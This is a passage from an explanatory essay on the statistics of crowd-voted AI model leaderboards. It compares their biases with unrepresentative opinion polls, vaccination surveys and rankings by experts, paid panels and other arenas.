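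Frauen and colleagues offer scores that don't rely on Bradley–Terry. For each prompt, they estimate how likely people are to prefer each model to each of the others. They then convert these probabilities into scores using a rule the analyst picks, and average the scores over prompts. One rule is the average win rate. Another is Rank Centrality, in which a hypothetical user keeps switching models, moving more often to models that people prefer to the current one. A model's score is the share of time this user spends with it.

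These rules can produce different rankings. If the example with 35%, 20% and 45% of users is treated as votes on a single prompt, the average win rate puts B first. Rank Centrality puts A first, because its random walk spends 37% of the time on A and 35% on B. Frauen and colleagues accept that no rule is best for every purpose. With their method, the analyst doesn't have to assume that the Bradley–Terry formula is true, but still has to decide what the ranking should reward.

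### The most votes and the most benefit

All of these rules count votes, and a vote doesn't record how much the choice mattered to the voter. A company that wants to help its users as much as possible may care about the average benefit instead.

Suppose each user gets a benefit between 0 and 1 from each model, and votes for A over B with probability

P(vote for A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (benefit from A − benefit from B)))

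β measures how consistently people vote for the option they prefer. At β = 10, someone who gains 0.3 from having A instead of B votes for A 95% of the time, and someone who gains 1.0 votes for A more than 99.99% of the time. The second gain is over three times as large, but it adds only about five percentage points to A's chance of getting the vote.

Now let 60% of users gain 0.3 from having A instead of B, and let the other 40% gain 1.0 from having B instead of A. Then

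A's win rate = 0.6 × 95.3% + 0.4 × 0.005% ≈ 57%

average gain from A = 0.6 × 0.3 − 0.4 × 1.0 = −0.22

Suppose 60% of users slightly prefer model A's tone, while the other 40% get working code only from model B. A wins the vote, but users as a whole would be better off with B.

If each user votes only once, no analysis of these votes could uncover the problem. A would win the same 57% of the votes if every user gained 0.029 from it, and it would then be the better choice for everyone.

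Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) prove in *The Sign Estimator* that the model with more votes in a pair also has the higher average benefit if users' benefits are spread symmetrically around the average. This means that for every user who values a model more than average, another values it less by the same amount. In the example, the minority's strong preference for B has no such counterpart. Symmetry may be reasonable for matters of taste, such as tone, but it is harder to believe when a few users depend on a model for work that the others never do.

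Even with symmetry, a Bradley–Terry fit across many different answers can get users' average preference wrong. Aouad and colleagues show that, in a simple model of users' preferences, the fit gives less weight to users who are sure of their choices. They instead pick the scores whose order agrees with the most votes, as Zhang and Chen also do. They developed this method for training language models and tested it on simulated users based on real people. The result contradicted the users' average preference in 8% of comparisons, against 12% for the standard fit.

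Without symmetry, a site that chooses a model by votes can lose most of the benefit its users could get. Suppose 4.8% of users gain 1.0 from one particular model and nothing from any other, while everyone else gains 0.01 from every model except that one. At β = 10, votes split 50–50 between every pair of models. The special model provides about five times as much benefit on average as any other, but the site can't tell from the votes which model it is.

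Gölz and colleagues use a population like this to prove that one vote per user isn't enough to recover average benefit. However many people vote, no method can guarantee that its choice comes closer to the best available average benefit than a factor of

(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when the list of models is long. At β = 10 the factor is 5. For the Bradley–Terry fit the guarantee is weaker still, by a factor of roughly two or more when β is large. These are worst cases, though, and real users may be nowhere near them.

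### Asking the same user again

More votes from each user could help, because they show how sure the user is. Aiyer and Shao (2026) calculate how many it takes in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* In their set-up, each user compares the same two models on the same task several times. If p is the user's chance of voting for A, the formula for votes gives their gain from A as

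gain = (1 / β) × log(p / (1 − p)) = (1 / β) × Σ (p^k − (1 − p)^k) / k, for k = 1, 2, 3, …

The term p^k is the chance that A wins k votes in a row, so a site can estimate it from k votes by the same user. One vote per user lets the site estimate only the first term of the sum, while ten votes let it estimate the first ten. Averaging over users then gives an estimate of the average gain.

The number of votes needed depends on Δ, the smallest difference in average benefit between any two models on the list. Aiyer and Shao prove that a number of votes proportional to log(1/Δ) from each user on each task is both necessary and sufficient. A more obvious method, estimating each user's gain separately and averaging the estimates, needs a number that grows at least as fast as 1/Δ². If Δ falls from 0.1 to 0.01, log(1/Δ) doubles, while 1/Δ² grows a hundredfold. Aiyer and Shao also have a randomised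 method that collects very few votes from most users and many from a handful. In one set of simulations, it averaged between 1 and 2.24 votes per user per task.

Those figures are encouraging, but the constants depend on β. When people almost always vote for the model they prefer, a user who has voted for A ten times out of ten might gain 0.5 from it or 1.0. In the example where 60% of users gain 0.3 from A and 40% gain 1.0 from B, the first ten terms of the sum still put A ahead. B overtakes A only after about 50 terms, which requires about 50 votes on the same task from some users.

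Arena is far from this. Its early users cast fewer than three votes each on average, and the site drew a new pair of models for every prompt. Aiyer and Shao also assume that a user's repeated votes are independent and that the analyst knows β. Independence would be hard to achieve because users remember their recent choices. The site might have to show new answers from both models each time, and users could get bored.

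### Separate rankings, or one that protects minorities

A site can also publish a separate ranking for each group of users or kind of task instead of a single compromise. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, using about 89,000 Arena votes covering 52 models and 116 languages. The top five models in the overall ranking moved 5 to 14 places on average when the ranking used only one language family. One of the five, Grok-4, came last in the Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hebrew.

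Some of this movement is probably chance, because Moondra and colleagues fitted rankings to groups with as few as 50 votes, fewer than the number of models. But when they fitted rankings to random groups of votes, the scores were much less spread out than in the language groups, so chance is unlikely to explain all of the movement.

Moondra and colleagues' other evidence is weaker than it looks. They report that 72% of the votes with a winner cancel out against an opposite vote on the same pair. A typical pair splitting 64 to 36 would produce that figure, whether users really disagree or are merely inconsistent. They also find that five rankings together "cover" 96% of the votes, compared with 21% for the overall ranking. But a vote counts as covered if any of the five predicts it well, and one ranking with widely spaced scores, together with its exact reverse, would cover nearly every vote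 in any dataset.

Separate rankings work if the site can tell which group a vote belongs to, each group has enough votes, and people within a group mostly agree. Language is easy to detect, but some speakers of every language may prefer short answers. Readers also need to know which group they belong to. A company that can offer only one model still has to decide how much weight to give each group.

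Haghtalab and colleagues keep a single list but reserve places for models that large minorities prefer. They call a top k stable unless more than 1/k of users prefer the same outside model to every model in it. In their divided population, 40% of users prefer f to all of a, b and c. That's more than a third, so a top three of a, b and c isn't stable, and one of the minority's models should replace one of the three.

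The algorithm also needs many votes. To select the top k models, it needs roughly k comparisons from each user, or somewhat more. It doesn't guarantee full stability, only that the share of users who prefer a model outside the top k stays below about 16/k. For a top ten, that limit is 160% of users, so it guarantees nothing. In experiments based on LMArena's data, the method did much better than its guarantee, and the Bradley–Terry ranking was sometimes unstable.

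### When users skip the vote

None of these corrections recovers the preferences of people who don't vote. PP-Rank corrects for the chance that the site draws a given pair, but assumes every battle ends in a vote. Frauen and colleagues also allow for prompts on which people vote less often, as long as the decision to vote doesn't depend on which answer the person prefers. Aiyer and Shao assume every user they ask will answer as often as needed.

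If the decision does depend on the preference, it can distort a whole leaderboard without leaving a trace. Suppose users who prefer model i's answer vote at rate a_i, whichever model it is up against. As before, the odds among voters for a pair i and j are then the true odds times a_i / a_j. If the true win rates fit the Bradley–Terry formula with scores s_i, the recorded ones fit it just as well, with scores

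s_i + log a_i

If a model's supporters are 20% more likely to vote than other models' supporters, the model gains 32 points on Arena's scale. In November 2026, only 29 points separated first place from tenth on the text board. No test of how well the scoring formula fits the votes could detect this gain.

An analyst can try to model the missing votes. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a review of the statistical literature, describes work that gives the probability of a missing comparison a logistic form because this makes the model easier to fit. That is a sensible choice for a statistician, but it gives no reason to think that users decide whether to vote in this way.

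If we assume nothing about the users who don't vote, we can be certain which of two models ranks higher only if one of them gets votes in more than half of all their battles, including the skipped ones. Arena's leader would win 78% of the recorded votes against the small IBM model, so its higher rank would be certain only if users voted in at least 64% of the battles between them.

A weaker assumption is that voting rates differ only up to some limit. If no model's supporters are more than 20% more likely to vote than another's, then any two models more than 32 points apart are in the right order, at least where the true win rates fit the formula. The site can't tell from the votes whether that limit is realistic, so it would still need an outside check of the kind Morandi and Viswanathan suggest.

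## Opinion surveys checked against known results

Researchers can check some opinion polls against official records, such as election results or health authorities' counts of vaccinated people. They can then see how far off an unrepresentative sample was and whether it still ranked the candidates or places correctly.

### Two election polls

In 1936 the *Literary Digest*, an American magazine that had correctly predicted the previous five presidential elections, sent postcards to about 10 million people asking how they would vote. According to totals reproduced on the website History Matters, 1,293,669 people chose the Republican, Alf Landon, and 972,897 chose President Franklin Roosevelt, which gave Landon 57% of the replies for the two men. On election day Roosevelt took about 62% of their combined vote and won every state except Maine and Vermont. The poll had understated his share by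 nearly 20 points, when anything over about 12 points was enough to put Landon ahead.

The magazine found most of its addresses in telephone books and car registration lists, and the usual explanation for its error is that people with phones and cars were well off and voted Republican. Lusinchi questions this. Whatever the cause, the magazine could have named the right winner, because it also knew how its respondents had voted in 1932. Runestone Academy, a publisher of online textbooks, reweights the replies in each state by past vote, which moves ten states to Roosevelt, including California and New York. He then wins with 276 electoral votes instead of losing with 161, although his lead is still much smaller than it was in the actual election.

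Past vote also helped to correct a far less representative poll. Wang and colleagues ran their 2012 election poll on the Xbox games console for the last 45 days of the campaign. Players had to find the poll themselves on the console's home page, and they could answer once a day. Of the respondents, 93% were men, compared with 47% of the electorate, and 65% were under 30, compared with 19%. Their raw answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, but Barack Obama won with 52% of the votes for the two men.

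Wang and colleagues reweighted the answers by eight traits, including party and 2008 vote, which respondents had reported before their first poll. They took each group's size from 2008 exit polls of 101,638 voters. On the day before the 2012 election, their adjusted figure for Obama was 0.6 points from the result. The median error across the fifty states and Washington, D.C. was 1.8 points. Even for women over 65, who must have been few among Xbox users, the poll's estimate of Obama's support was only one point from the 2012 exit poll figure (49.5% versus 48.5%).

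Wang and colleagues published this analysis after the election, so it is weaker evidence than a real forecast would have been. But they used population figures from 2008, and anyone with their data could have done the same calculation before election day.

Party and past vote matter so much because they almost determine how a person will answer. Suppose that in every group, Romney's supporters are 20% more likely to respond than Obama's. In a group of young men who are evenly split, this raises Romney's share from 50% to 54.5%. In a group of Republicans who voted for John McCain in 2008, perhaps 95% prefer Romney, and his share rises only to 95.8%. Sorting people by past vote therefore limits the bias within each group, even if the people who answer are unusual in other ways.

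The choice of traits probably matters more than the statistical method. In *High-Frequency Polling with Non-Representative Data*, Gelman, Goel and colleagues also tried raking, a simpler method that matches the sample to the population on each trait separately instead of on every combination of traits. Raking on age, sex, race, education, party and 2008 vote was enough to remove the apparent Romney landslide, although it tended to overstate Obama's support.

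### When the respondents change but opinions don't

Polls weighted only by demographics can show changes of opinion that mostly didn't happen. Romney did unexpectedly well in the first presidential debate on October 3, 2012, and Obama then fell sharply in the polls. In *The Mythical Swing Voter*, Rothschild, Goel and colleagues (2014) examined this drop using the 83,283 Xbox respondents who had joined before the debate and answered on an average of more than four days each.

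When Rothschild and colleagues adjusted the answers only for sex, race, age, education and state, Obama's estimated support fell by six points in four days. When they also adjusted for party, it fell by two or three points. For two weeks after the debate, Democrats were much less likely than Republicans to answer the poll. Demographic weights did not correct for most of this difference because the Democrats who stayed away were similar in age, sex and state to people who still answered. The researchers had recorded each person's party before the debate, so any Democrats who called themselves independents afterwards did not affect the adjustment.

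Too few Democrats responded after the debate, which was enough to put Romney in the lead when the responses were weighted only by demographics. Obama led throughout when the weights also included party.

Because many people answered repeatedly, Gelman and colleagues could also estimate how many switched sides between the week before the debate and the week after. About 3% of the electorate changed their answer, but most of them moved to or from "other". Only 0.5% switched from Obama to Romney, and 0.2% went the other way. The problem also appeared in conventional surveys. Gelman, Goel and colleagues (2016) added these to the games console data in the journal version of *The Mythical Swing Voter* and concluded that campaign events changed who answered more than they changed how people meant to vote.

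### Three surveys of vaccination

In 2021 several American surveys asked adults whether they had received a COVID-19 vaccine. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, by Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, compared three of them with the official count of first doses from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

| Survey | How it found people | Responses | Error in mid-May |
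|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | Invitations to Facebook users | 250,000 a week | +17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | Texts and emails from the Census Bureau | 75,000 every two weeks | +14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | Panel recruited by post from random addresses | 1,000 a wave | +4 points |

The smallest survey was the most accurate. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 waves, while the Facebook survey's intervals were too narrow to see on a graph and far from the CDC's figure. The CDC's count may be slightly off, but even if it were wrong by 5%, the two big surveys would still have been at least 14 and 11 percentage points too high.

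Both big surveys reweighted their answers, but this didn't correct their errors as it had for the Xbox poll. The Facebook survey's weights left out education. People with no more than a high school education made up 39% of American adults but only 21% of its weighted sample, and they were less likely to be vaccinated. Leaving out education can't be the whole explanation, because the Census Bureau weighted by education and race and its estimate was still more than ten points too high. Neither survey asked about political party, which is related both to vaccination and to answering surveys. Bradley and colleagues suspect that this contributed to the error, but they couldn't check without the data.

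Bradley and colleagues tested whether better weights explained why Axios–Ipsos was more accurate than the Facebook survey. They reweighted one Axios–Ipsos wave from March using only age and gender, the main traits in the Facebook survey's weights. The reweighted estimate was 2 points too high, compared with 11 points for the Facebook survey at the time. The weights therefore explain little of the difference, and the researchers attribute it to careful recruitment. Axios–Ipsos, for example, gave tablets and internet access to panel members who had neither.

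Question wording could be another reason. Alex Reinhart and Ryan Tibshirani, who helped design and run the Facebook survey at Carnegie Mellon University, point out in *Big data, big problems* that it asked people directly whether they'd had a vaccination. Axios–Ipsos asked whether they knew anyone who had, with "yes, I have" as one of the answers. An unvaccinated person could say yes about a relative, and might feel less pressure to lie. Nobody had asked the same people both questions, so the size of this effect is unknown.

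### Putting the states in order

A health official deciding where to send vaccination teams needs to know which states are behind, and may not mind if every state's figure is too high. Bradley and colleagues tested whether surveys put the states in the right order using Kendall's rank correlation, which compares two orderings of the same list. It is the share of pairs of states that the two lists put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + correlation) / 2, so a correlation of 1 means that the orderings are identical, and 0 means that they agree on half of the pairs, as expected by chance.

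| Survey and month | Average error in a state's level | Rank correlation with CDC | Pairs of states in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, March | +16 points | 0.31 | 66% |
| Facebook, May | at least as large | 0.78 | 89% |
| Census, March | +9 points | 0.26 | 63% |
| Census, May | at least as large | 0.74 | 87% |

In March the rankings were only moderately better than guessing. That month the Census survey estimated levels much more accurately than the Facebook survey but ranked the states no better. By May the rankings were quite good, even though the errors in the levels had not shrunk.

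Reinhart and Tibshirani attribute the improvement to growing differences between the states' vaccination rates. In March only older people, health workers and some other groups could get a vaccine, and most states had vaccinated between 20% and 40% of their people. Vaccination opened to all adults in April, and the differences between states grew. States are easier to rank when their rates differ more, just as AI models are easier to rank when they differ more in quality.

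To measure the difficulty, they simulated random samples of Americans and checked how well each would have ranked the states. For March 27, even 20,000 random respondents would barely have reached a correlation of 0.5. Matching the Facebook survey's ranking would have taken nearly 4,000 random respondents then, and 15,000 to 20,000 by summer. For the national vaccination rate, however, Bradley and colleagues calculate that in April the survey's estimate, based on 250,000 responses, was no more accurate than one from a random sample of fewer than 10 people.

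Reinhart and Tibshirani also show how the error in the level can grow while people's behaviour stays the same. If half the population is twice as likely as the other half to get vaccinated, and four times as likely to answer surveys, the survey figure is 1.2 times the true one at every stage of the campaign. When 15% of people have had a vaccine, the survey figure is 18%, an error of 3 points. When 60% have had one, it is 72%, an error of 12 points.

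If this factor were 1.2 in every state, the ranking would be correct. In the real data it varied from state to state. Suppose it is 1.25 in one state and 1.1 in another. If the true rates are 30% and 33%, the survey shows 37.5% and 36.3%, which is the wrong order. If the true rates are 50% and 65%, it shows 62.5% and 71.5%, which is the right order, even though both figures are further from the true rates than in the first case.

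The correlation of 0.78 in May, or 0.8 by Reinhart and Tibshirani's own calculation, supports their defence of using the survey to compare states. But relying on it would have been risky in March, when officials were still deciding who should get scarce doses. According to the preprint by Bradley and colleagues, the CDC ranked Massachusetts 7th for vaccination at the time, while both big surveys ranked it 48th.

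The surveys agreed with each other about Massachusetts, but samples that miss the same kinds of people can agree and both be wrong. In the preprint's March figures, the two surveys' rankings had a correlation of 0.49 with each other, but only 0.26 and 0.21 with the CDC's ranking. Some of this mismatch may be due to the CDC's state figures, which didn't yet include doses that states reported late.

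### Changes over time

The Facebook survey exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising, because its error grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May. Its designers had also recommended it for following trends, arguing that a constant bias cancels out when one week's estimate is subtracted from the next, but Bradley and colleagues reject that argument.

The figures from Yang and colleagues partly support both sides. Between February and mid-May, the survey's typical error was 12.8 points for the level of vaccination and 0.7 points for the change from one week to the next. The true rate was rising by about 4 points a week in April, so an error of 0.7 points is tolerable for judging whether this week was faster than last week. But the weekly errors mostly had the same sign, and 0.7 points a week adds up to about ten points over fourteen weeks. In India, where the survey's sample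 was 84% male before weighting, the typical error was 39 points for the level and 0.3 points for the weekly change.

Reinhart and Tibshirani also offer weaker evidence about trends. Within almost every state, the rank correlation over time between the survey's figures and the CDC's was above or close to 0.8. But the total number of first doses can only rise, so any survey whose figures rose steadily would also have had a high correlation.

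Yang and colleagues also compared women with men, a ranking of just two groups. The survey correctly found that more women than men were vaccinated. It understated the gap by about 3 points, while its estimate of the overall vaccination level in the same comparison was off by 18 points. Much of the bias must have been common to both sexes and so cancelled out. The same happens when two AI models are compared and dissatisfied users of both are equally likely to complain.

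### Experiments repeated on volunteers

Political scientists often run experiments inside surveys. They show an argument or a news story to randomly chosen respondents and measure how much it changes their answers. Many of these studies recruit workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, who tend to be younger, more educated and more liberal than other Americans.

*Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples* (Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix, 2018) compared the results of 27 experiments run on nationally representative samples with the results of repeating them on Mechanical Turk. It compared the effects separately for 16 kinds of people, such as women, conservatives or people over 60, which gave 393 comparisons. The effect differed significantly between the two samples in 59 comparisons, but no comparison showed significant effects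 in opposite directions. A later correction, *Errata On Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018)*, reduces the number of observations in the analysis from 101,745 to 69,599 but leaves every estimate unchanged.

This agreement could arise because the experiments affect everyone in much the same way, in which case it hardly matters who takes part. Or the experiments might affect people differently, but in ways unrelated to who volunteers for Mechanical Turk. If the second explanation were true, the groups that reacted most strongly in the national sample should usually have done so among the volunteers too. Coppock and colleagues found little sign of this. Within each experiment, the groups' effects were close to the average, and the small differences between them mostly didn't recur, so they concluded that people react in much the same way.

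In the two-group formula, the groups' shares among the volunteers were far from their shares in the population, but the difference between the groups was close to zero, so there was little bias.

The absence of reversals is weaker evidence than it sounds. Only fairly large effects are significant in a small subgroup, so the test would have missed reversals between small effects, and small differences decide the top of a leaderboard. Coppock and colleagues also caution that they could compare only broad groups, such as white and nonwhite respondents.

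Some effects do depend on a trait that volunteers lack. According to *Online panels in social science research*, Americans become more opposed to abortion if an interviewer first asks them to consider God's views on it, but this experiment failed on Mechanical Turk, where most people are atheists.

### What carries over to AI models

The state rankings are a useful precedent for ratings inside chatbot products, because each state had its own respondents, just as each model has its own users. The order was mostly right as long as the gaps between states were large compared with the differences in bias. In pairwise votes the same person judges both models, which removes the error caused by some people rating more harshly than others. It doesn't remove the bias that arises when people who like one writing style are more likely to visit the site.

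The reassuring results from survey experiments may not apply to rankings of AI models. People may well react similarly to a short news story, but users of AI models bring their own tasks and languages. Moondra and colleagues fitted separate rankings for different language families, and these rankings differed by more than chance would explain.

The Xbox poll's success would be hard to repeat with chatbot leaderboards. Exit polls showed what share of the electorate was young, female or Republican, and the poll's estimates could be checked against the election result. No comparable data show what chatbot users worldwide ask for or which model they prefer overall. Leaderboards also have no obvious equivalent of past vote. A site could ask visitors which chatbot they normally use and compare the answers with market figures, but this would help only if the answers predicted their votes. Party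 loyalty lasts for years and predicts votes very well, but loyalty to a chatbot may predict little when the site hides the models' names.

Reweighting can leave errors of several points, even with such a strong predictor. In *Online, Opt-in Surveys*, Goel, Obeng and Rothschild put 49 questions from two respected American surveys to about 1,000 people on Mechanical Turk and reweighted the answers by traits including party and past vote. The results differed from the original surveys by a median of 7 points. The original surveys differed from each other by about as much, so even a carefully chosen sample of AI users might not give a definitive answer.

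A 7-point error in a win rate could have moved any of the top ten models on Arena's September text board into first place, but it would not reverse the order of models as far apart as November's leader and the small IBM model.

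## Crowd rankings compared with those of other groups of raters

Researchers can check a leaderboard by having other people judge the same models, since there is no official count to compare it with. Arena's founders did this on a small scale in 2024. Other organisations have since built rankings from the votes of doctors, scientists, French internet users and a panel weighted to match the census.

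### Arena's check against experts

Chiang and colleagues took 160 past battles between GPT-4 Turbo, the leading model at the time, and Llama 2 13B, a small model from Meta. They took another 160 between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. Two experts, both graduate students at Berkeley, judged the battles again without knowing which model had written which answer. They spent three to five minutes on each battle and checked facts with a search engine.

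| | Against Llama 2 13B | Against GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo's win rate: Arena voters | 81.2% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo's win rate: expert 1 | 89.4% | 82.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo's win rate: expert 2 | 86.9% | 89.4% |
| Battles where voters and expert 1 agree | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| Battles where voters and expert 2 agree | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| Battles where the experts agree | 89.8% | 79.4% |

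Chiang and colleagues concluded that the votes were of decent quality. They attributed most of the gap between the voters and the experts to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

The agreement rates overstate how similarly the raters judged, because raters often agree by chance when one model nearly always wins. If a voter and expert 1 had ignored the answers and each picked GPT-4 Turbo at random at their usual rate, they would have agreed on 75% of the battles against Llama 2, leaving ties aside (0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106). They actually agreed on 73%. For expert 2 and the battles against GPT-3.5 Turbo, the same calculation gives 71%, but the actual rate was 83%, so in that case the voters and the expert were responding to the same things in the answers.

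Two groups can rank models in the same order even if they disagree on individual battles, as long as both prefer the same model overall. The voters and both experts put GPT-4 Turbo far ahead. The voters' margins were smaller than the experts' in all four comparisons, as careless voting would produce. If the experts' win rates were correct, random votes making up 15% to 33% of the total would explain the difference.

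Two groups of raters can agree on most battles and still rank the models differently. If they agree on a share g of the battles, a model's win rate can differ between the groups by up to 1 − g. For example, if experts prefer model A to model B in 52% of battles and voters agree with them on 96%, A's win rate among voters could be as low as 48%, which would put B ahead. This would happen if the voters chose B in every battle where the two groups disagreed.

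The check covered only pairs of models that were far apart in the ranking, and the experts judged answers to prompts written by Arena's visitors. It therefore couldn't show whether people with other tasks would rank the models differently. The experts may also have had a lot in common with the voters, since Chiang and colleagues expected Arena's users to be mainly hobbyists and researchers.

Other crowds have agreed much less with experts. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compares crowd workers' ratings of text summaries with experts' ratings. For one criterion, consistency, agreement between the two groups was −0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Gemma 3, a language model acting as a judge, scored 0.65 against the experts. The workers' most common rating was 4 on every criterion, while the experts' varied.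 Ratings that are too high or too low reduce the agreement score even if they rank the summaries correctly, so it may understate how well the workers could tell good summaries from bad ones.

### A panel weighted to the census

HUMAINE, a project by Prolific, a company that recruits paid research participants, is the largest attempt to replace the crowd with a sample of known make-up. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports that 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom compared 28 models.

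Prolific recruited participants in 22 groups: three age bands and four ethnic groups in each of the US and the UK, plus three political affiliations in the US and five in the UK. Each group supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, and one person could take part as a member of several groups. Participants earned £9 an hour and chose their own topics. Every message went to two anonymous models, and after at least three messages the participant chose an overall winner or a tie. Participants also compared the models on four narrower qualities, such as reasoning and style. A language model checked for people who typed single words or pasted the same message repeatedly, and Prolific removed those who ignored three warnings, fewer than 1.6% of the total.

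To analyse the votes, Petrova and colleagues gave each model an overall score and then adjusted it for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. They averaged these adjustments, weighting each group by its share of the census population, a form of post-stratification.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. A DeepSeek model came second. The next three, Magistral Medium, Grok 4 and Grok 3, were too close to rank reliably, as were many of the models further down.

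The 95.6% applies to the two countries' populations combined, but rankings varied by age and country. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it came fifth in the US and tenth in Britain. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first among the older group in both countries.

A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Some models did about equally well with every group while others varied much more, according to Hugging Face's *HUMAINE*, a post introducing the leaderboard.

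Some of this movement must be chance. With about 2,000 pairwise comparisons in a group, each of the 28 models appears in roughly 140, so its win rate has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. If the models' true win rates were spread evenly between 30% and 70%, noise of this size would move a model by about two places on average, even if every group had the same tastes.

Petrova and colleagues' method reduces noise by pulling each group's scores towards the overall scores. The 2.8-place shift for age is therefore probably more than chance, especially since the political and ethnic groups were of similar size and their rankings moved much less. The shifts of 1.5 and 1.3 places are harder to interpret. Sorting the participants into random groups and measuring how far the ranks move, as Moondra and colleagues did in their study of languages, could show whether these shifts are also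 more than chance.

HUMAINE's participants are still volunteers who chose to join a paid panel and then to take part in a study about AI. The weights correct for age, ethnicity and politics but not for education, income or experience with chatbots.

The method also assumes that the effects of age, ethnicity and politics simply add up. Petrova and colleagues tested this assumption on how often people declared a tie. In the UK, the tie rate for one combination of politics and ethnicity differed from the prediction by 8.5 percentage points, although some combinations had very few comparisons, one only 26.

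All three authors work for Prolific, which sells access to panels like this one, so it would benefit if developers stopped trusting free votes from websites. The authors have released the data, so other researchers can check the result.

### Arenas with other voters

The French government's arena, compar:IA, allows the most direct comparison with Arena because it works much like it and offers many of the same models. By February 2026 it had collected more than 250,000 votes, and 89% of its prompts were in French. According to *compar:IA*, nearly a third of the prompts were about science or education, perhaps because schools use the site heavily. Prompts about confidential work are probably rare, since the government may publish whatever users type. The site doesn't record voters' age or profession, so nobody can reweight its votes to match the French population.

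Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, ranked AI models using 137,293 French-language votes that picked a winner. Across the 49 models also ranked by Arena in July 2026, the two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.79, where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. If the scores behind both rankings roughly follow a bell curve, the rankings agree on the order of about 80% of pairs of models. Their true agreement is probably somewhat higher, because chance errors in either ranking lower the correlation.

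Language doesn't seem to explain much of the disagreement. Arena also publishes a ranking based only on French conversations, which had a correlation of 0.78 with the French site's ranking across 40 shared models.

Formatting makes a large difference to some models' ranks on the French site. Its leaderboard has a switch for style control, a statistical adjustment that tries to remove the effect of answer length and formatting. On July 27, 2026, turning it on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. Mistral Medium formats its answers heavily, and voters on the French site tend to choose answers with more bold text. French taste is a less likely explanation for its high rank without the adjustment, because voters can't see the models' names and another Mistral model did well with HUMAINE's British and American participants. However, when Zilinskas and colleagues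 adjusted for formatting, the correlation with Arena's ranking only rose from 0.79 to 0.80, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A site for clinicians has far fewer votes. In *MedArena*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) let clinicians ask their own medical questions and compare two anonymous answers. They checked American users' licences. By November 2025, 357 clinicians had cast 1,571 votes. That was enough to separate the leader, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, with 1128 points, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, near the bottom with 865. The gap gives Gemini an expected win rate of 82% against Claude. Six models in between scored from 952 to 1021, but there were too few votes to put them in order because their confidence intervals all overlapped.

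Experts don't necessarily base their votes on accuracy. The clinicians gave a reason for only 153 of their votes, citing depth and detail in about a third of these and accuracy in about a fifth. Like the French voters, they favoured answers with more bold text.

In *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 102 researchers used a site for comparing AI models to ask questions about the scientific literature. For each question, the site retrieved passages from papers, and two models wrote answers based on them. The researchers cast 20,832 votes on the answers, and the site later added votes from the wider scientific community. When a second researcher from a similar field judged a sample of the same answers, the two researchers agreed 82% of the time. Researchers who judged the same answers after at least two weeks agreed with their earlier votes 94% of the time.

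Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, has a ranking from a more general group than the scientists. It gives its contributors free access to many chatbots and sometimes asks them to compare two answers in the middle of a conversation. Voting is voluntary and unpaid, according to Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025). Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) reports that the contributors' median age is 31 and that 89% have a degree. Only 12% of their prompts are about coding.

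Nine models appear in both rankings, allowing for small differences in version, but the Spearman correlation between their ranks is only 0.20. Scale AI's users ranked GPT-4.1 first of the nine and o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, seventh, while the scientists ranked them the other way round. Without o3 and the smaller, related model o4-mini, the correlation is 0.61. Neither correlation is precise with so few models, but the disagreement about o3 is large. GPT-4.1's expected win rate against o3 is 56% on Scale AI's scores and 32% on the scientists'.

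Presentation may explain part of this. Scale AI noticed that o3 and o4-mini often returned plain text to users who liked formatted answers, whereas Zhao and colleagues removed the formatting from every model's answers. But Scale AI's scores already control for style, so the difficulty of the questions probably matters too. Scale AI found that extended reasoning helped Claude models on difficult prompts but made little difference on easier ones. The two groups also disagreed about GPT-5. Scale AI (2025) reported in November that its users consistently ranked GPT-5 significantly lower than other models, but the scientists ranked it third.

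### Different people or different tasks

Comparing two arenas can't show whether the voters or their tasks caused a difference, because both differ between arenas. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) gave the same people several kinds of task, asking them to have some conversations on any subject, some about their values and some about controversial topics. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), the study had 1,500 participants from 75 countries, who rated answers from up to four models on a sliding scale in the first turn of each conversation.

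Kirk and colleagues based the ranking on participants who had completed equal numbers of each kind of conversation. Zephyr 7B, a small open model, ranked high in conversations about controversial topics but not in conversations where participants could choose any subject. Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. The participants were the same, so the difference must have come from what they talked about.

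The ranking also varied by participants' region. Of the 21 models, Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa than overall, and Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower in the United States. These shifts are less certain, because even random samples of 100 participants gave noisy rankings and people from different regions may have asked different things.

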